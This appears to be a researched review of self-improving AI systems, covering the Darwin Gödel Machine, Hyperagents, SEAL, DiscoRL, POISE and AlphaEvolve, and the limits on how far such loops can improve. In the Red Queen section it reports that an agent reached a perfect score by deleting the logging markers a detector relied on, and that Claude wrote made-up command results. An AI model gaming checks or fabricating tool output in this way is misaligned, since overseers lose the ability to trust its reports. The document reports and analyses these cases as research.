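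### Can a loop without an outside signal improve indefinitely?

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) generalise from results like these in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Suppose developers train a successor only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs. If the training works perfectly, the successor behaves exactly like the predecessor. If it doesn't, the successor will differ, but nothing in the procedure makes the difference an improvement. To produce better models, the loop needs some way to judge outputs other than by their agreement with the current model.

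They add a limit from information theory, the data-processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and Z is made from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anything that later generations of a model derive from the first model's training data alone can't contain more information about the world than that data does. Information here means mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if the original data include no measurement of a river's depth, rewriting the data won't produce one.

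But this limit applies to information, and a system can become far more capable without new information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and AlphaZero needed only computation to find much better moves than it started with. Mathematical proofs likewise follow from axioms that the prover already has. Zenil and colleagues accept this point, and say that different search procedures can make different parts of the same information usable. Their inequality therefore seriously limits what an isolated system can learn about rivers or diseases, but only weakly limits its progress in games and mathematics.

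The argument doesn't apply to loops that contain a verifier. A proof checker, a program's test suite or a laboratory measurement can reject an output however confident the model is, and Zenil and colleagues count all of these as outside correction. Their argument also allows for full automation, since a system that ran its own experiments with no people involved would still be getting corrections from the world. According to their title, a "singularity" isn't near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this as building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations and formal rules, and they include any neural network that can do it. They say the developers of Fable and Astra, current models from Anthropic and OpenAI, are already moving in this direction. Their argument is a good one against loops of pure imitation, but no leading developer relies on those alone.

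The outside signal can also be small. In their simplest model, a share α of each round's data comes from outside, and the fraction of the initial error left after t rounds is (1 − α)ᵗ. With 1 per cent outside data, 37 per cent of the error is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. Zenil and colleagues also argue that it is too strong to claim the outside share must stay above some minimum, which agrees with Turgeman and Tirer's result.

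A model's own judgement falls between imitation and verification. Zhou's judge added no outside information, but it could reject the writer's errors by working out its own answer. Such loops can improve a model until its judgement no longer separates its good answers from its bad ones, as happened in Song's experiments.

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind was more optimistic in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argued that a system closed to outside input can master any ability if it meets three conditions: its feedback is informative and matches the intended goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power. He and Zenil disagree less than they seem to, because Schaul's closed system may contain the rules that score a game, which Zenil treats as a check from outside the model. Each loop described so far is weak in its feedback, the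 breadth of its experience, or both.

| Loop | Feedback | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's self-play | Exact result of every game | Very broad, but self-play of this type left KataGo unable to defend its rings |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reliable for final answers, absent for the reasoning | Solutions its base model sometimes writes |
| Copying with replaced data | None | Narrows every round |
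| Zhou's self-judging model | Accepts most wrong answers | Four attempts at each of 128 problems per round |

Capacity also matters, as fixed-size game networks showed when they plateaued. A verifier meets only the first condition, and only for the property it checks. The bell-curve loop had a perfect verifier, but its gains shrank because its experience narrowed each time. To keep improving, it would need a source of answers unlike those it already gives, such as new problems, a search that finds better solutions, or outside data.

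## An agent that rewrites its own code around a fixed model: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent can improve by editing its own harness while its model's weights stay the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeats this process many times and tests each new version on programming tasks.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes a change first and then measures the result, unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before any change. It starts with a single coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that can only display or overwrite a whole file. Each round has five steps.

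1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, worded like a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
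5. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight drops to 0.05, and the system is about equally likely to pick either.

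Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being selected, so a line of agents can recover from a bad change. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine could have made those changes only after proving that they would be beneficial later. But test results, unlike a proof, are evidence only about tasks similar to those in the test.

The recursion is in step 3. If p is the parent and c the new agent, then

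c = p.modify(p)

The first p is the agent, and the second is the code it edits. If an earlier round gave p a better tool for changing files, p now uses that tool to edit its own code.

The agents can't change the weights of any model, the test tasks or their scoring, the instructions that o1 follows in step 2, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite those rules too, since they are code, but that this might take exponentially more compute.

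### Scores, cost and discoveries

SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, many of which require changes to several files. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample of Polyglot tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Of the human-designed open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, the best scored 51.0 per cent on the same tasks with the same model.

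The final scores are probably a little too high, because the search used the same tasks to choose between agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the score rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. There was no such check for SWE-bench, but the agent developed on it scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which its search had not used. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent.

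Most of the discoveries would be familiar to a programmer. The file tool could now show selected lines and replace one passage without overwriting the rest of the file. The agent began to check whether its solution had changed any source files, and to try again if it had changed only the tests. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

Several attempts take more compute than one, and Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents generally cost more to run. They did not compare the final agent with a starting agent that had the same budget per task, so part of the gain may come from making more attempts per task.

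They did test whether the changes still helped when they put a different model into the harness.

| Benchmark used for the search | Model in the harness | Starting agent | Best agent found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
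| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. That's fair for SWE-bench but overstated for Polyglot, where the gain nearly vanished. Perhaps the Polyglot search mainly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting harness, since both Claude models already did much better than o3-mini with that harness.

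### How much of the gain came from self-editing?

In one comparison run, the starting agent, g₀, made every edit:

c = g₀.modify(p)

The agents in the archive could still improve at programming, but the agent that modified them stayed the same. Two other runs kept the self-editing and changed how the system chose parents.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
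| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed improver, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. About three fifths of the improvement therefore required only a capable model to propose changes and a test to choose among them, without recursion.

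The remaining 10 or 11 points are the evidence for recursion. The fixed improver's gains tapered off early, and only 32.5 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. The full system's Polyglot result is unlikely to be luck, because three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

But the full system also cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench as the versions with a fixed improver or without an archive, which each cost about $10,000 per run. The version that always edited the best agent barely outperformed the one with a fixed improver, although it also edited itself. Self-editing seems to have been worthwhile only when combined with a broad search.

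The two runs also built different archives, so by the end their improvers were working on different code. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore don't accept a comparison between an evolving and a frozen improver as sufficient evidence that the improver got better. A swap test, in which an early and a late improver edit the same agent with the same budget, would separate the effect of a better improver from the effect of different starting code.

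### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM relies on the fact that its test tasks and its self-edits are both programming. An agent that gets better at one should therefore get better at the other, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit the whole program, including itself. The meta agent replaces the DGM's fixed diagnosis step, and initially its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The archive remains, and in the main experiments the model, the test tasks, the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents are still fixed.

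On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The researchers then ran it for 100 rounds on two other jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which requires a different reward function. The table gives median test scores over five runs for each version of the search.

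| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM, with its instructions for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions that people rewrote for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

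The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would get about half the decisions right, so the improvement is smaller than the rise to 0.710 suggests. The full system's lead over the DGM with rewritten instructions was not statistically significant on either job. The full system's clearest benefit is that it didn't need those instructions, which people had to write separately for each job.

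The meta agents also added useful features to themselves. One wrote a program to track scores across generations. Another kept notes on what had worked, along with a plan to combine one generation's critical reasoning with another's more balanced decisions.

To test whether such changes had produced a better improver, Zhang and colleagues tried the evolved meta agents on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve the original task agent. The evolved meta agents raised the score from 0.0 to 0.620, while the original meta agent's median score stayed at 0.0. Both had the same starting point and number of rounds, so this is much better evidence than the DGM's comparison runs that the improver itself had improved. Some of the difference again comes from the ability to fix the answer format, which had kept the starting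 score at zero.

The advantage did not last when the researchers unfroze the meta agents and allowed 200 rounds. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The evolved hyperagents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with their meta agents frozen, so running four times as many rounds and letting the meta agents keep improving added only 0.010. In this experiment, the better improver reached roughly the same level sooner. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder at higher scores, and they don't claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

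### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the evaluator too

A fixed evaluator limits the search to tasks with a usable score, and an agent may raise its score without doing the task. The second problem occurred in a separate DGM experiment. Claude sometimes wrote a made-up command and result as text instead of running the command, and the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. Their detector checked for markers that the harness added to records of real tool use. After two edits, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that added the markers. It had no access to the detector but could edit the logging that the detector relied on.

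Other projects have changed different parts of the search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which edits its tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evaluator along with the agents. It keeps the objective fixed during each period of the search, called an epoch, so that all the agents compete on the same terms. The objective can then change before the next epoch, for instance to include harder tasks or a better evaluator.

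On programming tasks, where tests show whether a solution works, the evolving evaluator supplies an additional signal. The resulting agents outperformed HGM-H, a baseline from the Huxley-Gödel line, on both coding benchmarks. The system also improved at writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark can't score directly.

The coding result is easier to interpret because the tests measure quality independently of the evolving evaluator. For papers, a higher score in a later epoch could mean a better paper or a more lenient evaluator. Comparisons within an epoch are fair, but comparing agents across epochs still requires a fixed outside test. In Zhou's self-judging model, the judge's approval rose substantially while accuracy stayed flat.

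### Skills written by people and by models

A simpler way to change a harness is to add a skill, which is a set of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with code. The SkillsBench benchmark measures whether skills help. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, its first results covered seven combinations of agent and model on 86 tasks in 11 fields, from healthcare to software engineering. Programs with fixed rules checked the agents' output.

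Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, from 24.3 to 40.6 per cent (figures are rounded). Skills that the models wrote for themselves gave no measurable benefit, lowering the rate by 1.3 points on average. The human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on tasks the model already did well, where the skill gave it conflicting guidance.

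*SkillsBench* (2026) describes a later edition, in which human skills raised scores by an average of 16.6 points over 87 tasks and 18 combinations, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across editions because the tasks have changed, but the average gain is similar in both.

Selection probably explains most of why the DGM succeeded where self-written skills failed, even though a model writes the change in both cases. Nearly half of the DGM's self-edits produced an agent that could no longer edit code, and without an archive the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. A typical self-written change to a harness may therefore be useless or harmful, but the best of 80 tested changes, each building on earlier successes, can be very good.

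### Compounding under a ceiling

The argument for compounding is that a better programmer writes better changes to its own code, which make it a better programmer still. The DGM's lead over the version with a fixed improver fits this account, and the maths-grading test shows that an evolved meta agent can be a better improver than the original. Neither experiment shows that each gain in the improver made the next one larger, and in the longer grading runs progress had almost stopped.

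The fixed model is a likely reason. A harness can give a model better tools, more attempts and a record of past failures, but the model still has to understand the problem and write the solution. It also has to write the changes to the harness, so its limits affect those changes too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 50.0 per cent in the DGM's best harness after 80 rounds. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the same harness raised the score to 59.5 per cent without further search.

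Nobody knows exactly how far an agent can improve while its model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains, and a harness that allows more attempts or stores more knowledge can raise performance for some time. Better models may also make some of these gains obsolete. The researchers acknowledge that newer models need simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks, though they expect external memory, advanced tools and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks.

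The fixed model limits how well the agent can perform, and the agent could raise this limit itself only by changing the model. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out of the DGM because of the computing it would require.

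## A change to how a model learns: SEAL and DiscoRL

Two systems from 2025 change how experience updates a model's weights, a step the Darwin Gödel Machine left unchanged. In SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a language model writes its own training material and learns to write it better. In DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, a neural network replaces the learning algorithm for game-playing agents.

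### Inner and outer loops

Both systems have one loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary learning, in which the operator I trains a model on data for one task, m₁ = I(m₀, D). The outer loop changes how that learning happens. If O stands for whatever makes the change, then

I₁ = O(I₀)

Researchers call the outer loop meta-learning, or learning to learn. AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had only an inner loop, because people fixed I in advance. SEAL changes the part of I that produces the training data and, in one experiment, the training settings. DiscoRL changes the update rule itself. The outer loop is slow in both systems because scoring a learning procedure requires training a model with it and then testing that model.

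### One cycle of SEAL

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues compare SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture material as notes before an exam. They call the model's notes a "self-edit". In their main experiment, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, has to learn facts from short passages.

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which is the self-edit.
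2. The system trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit. To save compute, this adjusts only a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the self-edit's score.
4. The system repeats this for five self-edits on each of 50 passages, keeps the best one for each passage, and trains the original model to write self-edits like those.

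Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, and step 4 is the outer loop. The copies aren't used after they are scored, so the outer loop makes the model better at writing self-edits but doesn't teach it the 50 passages. Step 4 works like STaR, except that it selects training material instead of solutions. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but found it unstable here. Each round needs new scores because a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one.

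### What the outer loop added

The table shows the percentage of 974 questions the model answered correctly after two rounds. In the first column it learned one passage at a time, and in the second it learned 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications from the original Qwen model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
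| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Much of the improvement came simply from training on implications, which doesn't require an outer loop. The outer loop added 7.3 points with single passages and 2.8 with 200. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is only about seven questions in the first column, too few to count as a win, but is more substantial in the second.

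Zweiger and colleagues then tried other instructions for writing the self-edit, all with single passages.

| Instruction | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
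| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list or several rewritten versions improved results more than two rounds of the outer loop did with the original instruction. The outer loop still improved results with these new instructions, so its gains did not come only from longer output. The average gain fell from 5.0 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second.

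The second experiment let the model choose training settings. It used puzzles from ARC, where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule connecting them and applies it to a new grid. Each self-edit specified which kinds of extra example to make (by rotating the grids, for instance), the learning rate, how many times to go through the data, and whether to train on all the text or only the answers. The researchers ran the outer loop on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits per puzzle, then had the model write five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles.

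Of those 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer. The figure was 20 per cent before the outer loop, and without any training on the puzzle the model solved none. Human-chosen settings scored 100 per cent. The researchers had picked only puzzles that this small model, Llama 3.2 1B, could solve with good settings, so the scores are weak evidence of its ability on ARC in general. One human-chosen configuration worked for all eight puzzles, so the model may have learned one good configuration instead of learning to fit the settings to the puzzle.

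### Slow scoring and forgotten passages

Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. SEAL scored every self-edit three times to reduce noise, so a round with 50 passages required 750 small training runs, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. By contrast, a few lines of code could check a maths answer during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Scoring that model's 5.3 million attempts one after another, at SEAL's minimum of 30 seconds each, would take five years.

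SEAL also needs questions and answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself while the passage is still in its context. People would then not have to supply them, but this would bring back the weakness of Zhou's self-judging model, since a model that misread the passage could write questions that reward the misreading.

In normal use the updates would have to accumulate. When the researchers gave the model a stream of passages and updated its weights after each one, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. The model did not collapse completely, and its training had not rewarded it for remembering. But a loop that loses part of each earlier gain has to keep making up that loss before it can progress. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz,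 Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding new weights at intervals, copying recent knowledge into them, and then having the model rehearse that knowledge on data it generates.

### DiscoRL: a network as the learning rule

In reinforcement learning, people have usually written the update rule as equations. One example is DQN, a 2015 algorithm for playing Atari games. Its network estimates the future reward from each action, and training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the network's estimate for the next state. People chose both what the network predicts and how training corrects it.

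*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to learn update rules automatically, using simple tasks such as grid worlds. DiscoRL, described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), does this on a much larger scale, with a "meta-network" that acts as the update rule. An agent produces a policy, π, which gives a probability for each action, along with two sets of numbers, y and z. The numbers in y depend on the situation, and those in z also depend on the action. The researchers don't specify in advance what y and z should predict.

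The meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, consisting of the agent's outputs, the rewards, and whether the game ended. It puts out a target for each output, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then adjusts its own weights, θ, to reduce

loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D measures the distance between a target and an output, and L_aux covers two further predictions whose meaning people did fix. The meta-network reads the stretch of play backwards, so the target for a move can depend on what happened after it. It works from the agent's outputs and rewards, not from the screen, so the same rule can train agents on games with different images and controls.

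The meta-network starts with random weights, η, and so begins as a random update rule. A large population of agents plays many games and learns from the targets it produces. The outer loop then adjusts η by the meta-gradient:

∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)]

J is the agents' performance. The first factor is how a change in η would have changed the agents' final weights, θ, and the second is how a change in those weights changes J. Suppose an agent has a single weight. If raising η by one unit would have raised θ by 0.2, and each unit of θ adds 5 points to performance, then raising η by one unit adds about 1 point, so the outer loop raises η. The calculation covers only a limited window of updates, so it can miss effects that appear much later.

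The system also replaces agents with untrained ones every 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for both new and trained agents. After discovery, the researchers freeze η and use the rule to train new agents from scratch.

### Atari, unseen games and more environments

A reader's notes on the *Nature* article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), give the main results for two versions of the rule. The researchers discovered Disco57 using 57 Atari games. For Disco103, they added the 16 ProcGen games, whose levels a program generates, and 30 three-dimensional DMLab tasks.

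| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | Above published rules designed by people | About the same |
| ProcGen | Unseen, but above published methods | Used in discovery, and higher |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen, competitive | Unseen, human level |
| NetHack, a long dungeon game | Unseen, third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | Unseen, higher |
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | Unseen, lower | Unseen, close to the best result |

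Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, where scores usually put random play at 0 and a human player at 1. The score is an interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results. The agents were new, but the outer loop had tuned the rule on the same 57 games, so the results on unseen games are better evidence that the outer loop found a general way to learn. On Sokoban, MuZero, a human-designed successor of AlphaZero, still had the best result.

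Oh and colleagues conclude that discovery improves with more, and more varied, environments. The comparison fits that conclusion, but Disco103 also used nearly twice the compute, with 2,048 chip cores for 60 hours against 1,024 for 64 hours. The extra compute may account for part of the difference. Both runs took a lot of compute, but a developer has to run discovery only once and can then use the rule on any number of agents. Discovering the best Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each.

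Smaller independent tests are less favourable. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents on six tasks, using numerical descriptions of the game instead of images. Disco103 beat DQN on two of them, with average scores of 874 to 409 on Qbert and 441 to 389 on Seaquest. It lost on the other four, including Breakout, where it scored 1.6 to DQN's 9.2. These agents were unlike the ones DiscoRL used for discovery and had far less time to learn, so the test doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, but it shows that a rule that performs very well in one setting can do worse than a much older rule in another.

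Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, these agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained by a standard method. But in a short navigation experiment, the partner's learning hid a slight decline in the Disco103 agent. The pair's score rose, but the agent did slightly worse than before when it was paired with its original partner again.

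If discovery depends on varied environments, the supply of games built by people could become a limit. Gaspard generated games from random neural networks, kept 16 on which DQN-style agents could learn something useful, and trained a new rule on them. The new rule did better than the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, including the six designed by people, but it lost to DQN on all six of those. Gaspard ran discovery only once, on about 225 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, so it is still unknown how far generated games can replace those built by people.

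### Language models that propose learning algorithms

A language model can also search for learning algorithms by writing them as code, which people can read and check much more easily than a meta-network's weights. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the ways of searching for such algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found new algorithms that outperformed the best existing ones in games with hidden information.

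Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, searched for a better way to train language models. Their system, POISE, starts from the training algorithm GRPO. In each round, a formula picks an earlier algorithm from an archive, favouring those that scored well, differ from the others or seem likely to lead to strong new ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposes changes to it, writes the code and checks it. The system uses the new algorithm to train a separate model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 5,000 maths problems and tests the result. Gemini then adds an explanation of what worked or failed to the archive for use in later rounds. Chen and colleagues use the term "scientific amnesia" for the opposite problem, in which results improve from one research campaign to the next but knowledge of method does not build up.

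In a search of 64 algorithms, including GRPO, the weighted average score on six maths tests rose from 47.8 to 52.5. This table compares GRPO with the best algorithm found.

| Test | Measure | GRPO | Best algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Solved in 32 tries | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Solved in 32 tries | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| AMC | Solved in 32 tries | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | Solved in one try | 72.4% | 73.6% |
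| Minerva | Solved in one try | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| OlympiadBench | Solved in one try | 35.4% | 35.3% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise there is from 8 problems solved to 13. Because the average gives extra weight to that test, those five problems account for about 70 per cent of the overall gain. The search also used this average to choose between algorithms, so the top score is probably too high, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's was. On the three tests that allowed only one try, accuracy hardly changed. The result is promising, but confirming it would require repeated runs and a fresh set of problems.

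The explanation for the gain is also uncertain. Xia and colleagues attribute it partly to "analytic-variance scaling", which divides each advantage by

√(mean of r² − (mean of r)²)

with a minimum value to keep the divisor from getting too small. But this expression is just another way to write the standard deviation that GRPO already divides by. An ancestor of the algorithm had switched to scaling over the whole batch, so the change mostly restored GRPO's own scaling. The same version also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker incentive for varied output, and Xia and colleagues accept that the gain reflects the combination.

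The other main change, validity masking, is easier to justify. Suppose four attempts are badly formatted and score −1, and four are well formatted but wrong and score 0. The group's average is −0.5, so GRPO gives the well-formatted wrong answers a positive advantage and reinforces them. Validity masking averages only the well-formatted attempts, so these answers get an advantage of zero.

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, weak candidates sometimes had strong descendants. The best algorithm descended from one that scored 44.2, below GRPO's score. The researchers could also direct the search. When they asked for shorter answers, one resulting algorithm cut the average answer length by 29 per cent and still scored 51.7.

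### What a second turn would require

Suppose a training run with the old learning procedure adds 10 points to a model's score, and the outer loop finds a procedure that adds 15. Every later run then adds 15 points. The improvement lasts, but it doesn't keep growing, because the search hasn't improved. Running the same outer loop again might find a procedure that adds 17, though the easiest improvements will probably be gone by then. The gains compound only if the new procedure also makes the search for its successor more productive, so that O improves along with I.

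SEAL partly does this. The first round trains the model that writes self-edits in the second, so each round builds on the last. But the outer loop's method of learning, which is to keep the best self-edits and imitate them, stays as people designed it. The model uses self-edits to learn about passages, never to get better at writing self-edits. A second turn would require the model to do the latter, for instance by studying the scores of its past self-edits and writing training examples from what it finds.

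In DiscoRL, the current rule trains the agents whose play provides the next meta-gradient, so the rule contributes to its own improvement within a run. But the method that adjusts the meta-network stays fixed, and Disco57 was not used to find Disco103. An agent that gets better at Atari can't design a better update rule. Researchers could in principle treat the search as a game, in which each move changes the rule and the score is how well new agents learn with it, and use Disco103 to train the player. But scoring each move would take at least one training run, so the player would get very little experience.

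Tuning a discovered rule for longer doesn't necessarily improve it either. Luo and Li continued the outer loop over several generations of agents, and whether the new rule helped on other tasks depended on how the agents' partners had learned during tuning.

POISE has a more practical way to begin a second round of improvement. Gemini proposed the algorithms, but they were used to train only the small Qwen model, so Gemini itself did not improve. Developers could instead use the best algorithm to train a model capable of proposing algorithms, then have that model repeat the search with the same budget. This would work only if an algorithm chosen on a model with 1.5 billion weights also helped a far larger one, and if training on maths problems made the larger model better at designing algorithms. Xia and colleagues have not tested either condition.

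*DiscoGen* (2026) describes a more direct way to change the improver, which is to generate many algorithm-discovery tasks and use them to revise the discovery agent's instructions. One set of instructions, produced from a single task, includes advice to start by enlarging the network and a warning that a hidden layer of 256 units can lower the score on the Atari game Freeway. Advice this specific may not help with other tasks, which is a reason to generate many of them. But the loop that revises the instructions follows a fixed procedure of its own. However many outer loops are added, the outermost one stays unimproved unless something the inner loops produce can do its job.

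## AI systems that edit training code: AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and A-Evolve-Training

The code that trains a model is ordinary software, so a coding agent can edit it, run it and keep the versions that do better. POISE searched for learning algorithms this way. Other systems apply the same approach to the rest of training, from the low-level routines that run on the chips to the whole recipe for post-training, the stage that teaches a base model to follow instructions and solve problems. In principle, the model from a better training run could then edit the code for the next one.

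### AlphaEvolve: faster code for training Gemini

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and usually writes the evaluator. The system then repeats four steps.

1. It takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with feedback on how they did.
2. Google's Gemini models propose edits to the marked blocks. The faster model, Gemini Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger one, Gemini Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
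3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The database stores the promising programs, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which of them go into later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on using AlphaEvolve for open problems in mathematics, compares the system's process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs instead of only the current best.

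One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small routine that carries out a basic operation on a chip. Gemini's training constantly uses this kernel to multiply large matrices, and the kernel's speed depends on how it divides each matrix into blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to divide them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the result made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that the 23 per cent is an average, measured against rules that experts had designed.

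Kernels suit this kind of loop because a program can check that the answer is still right and measure the speed. AlphaEvolve took days of automated experiments to do kernel work that had taken experts weeks. Its other early successes could also be checked and measured automatically. It sped up another kernel, for the attention calculation in language models, by up to 32.5 per cent, found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, and removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit on one of Google's AI chips.

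Outside researchers were cautious at the time. Simon Frieder of the University of Oxford told *Scientific American* ("New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science") that the system would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can state as problems for code to solve. Huan Sun of Ohio State University wanted a wider community to test it before she believed the results.

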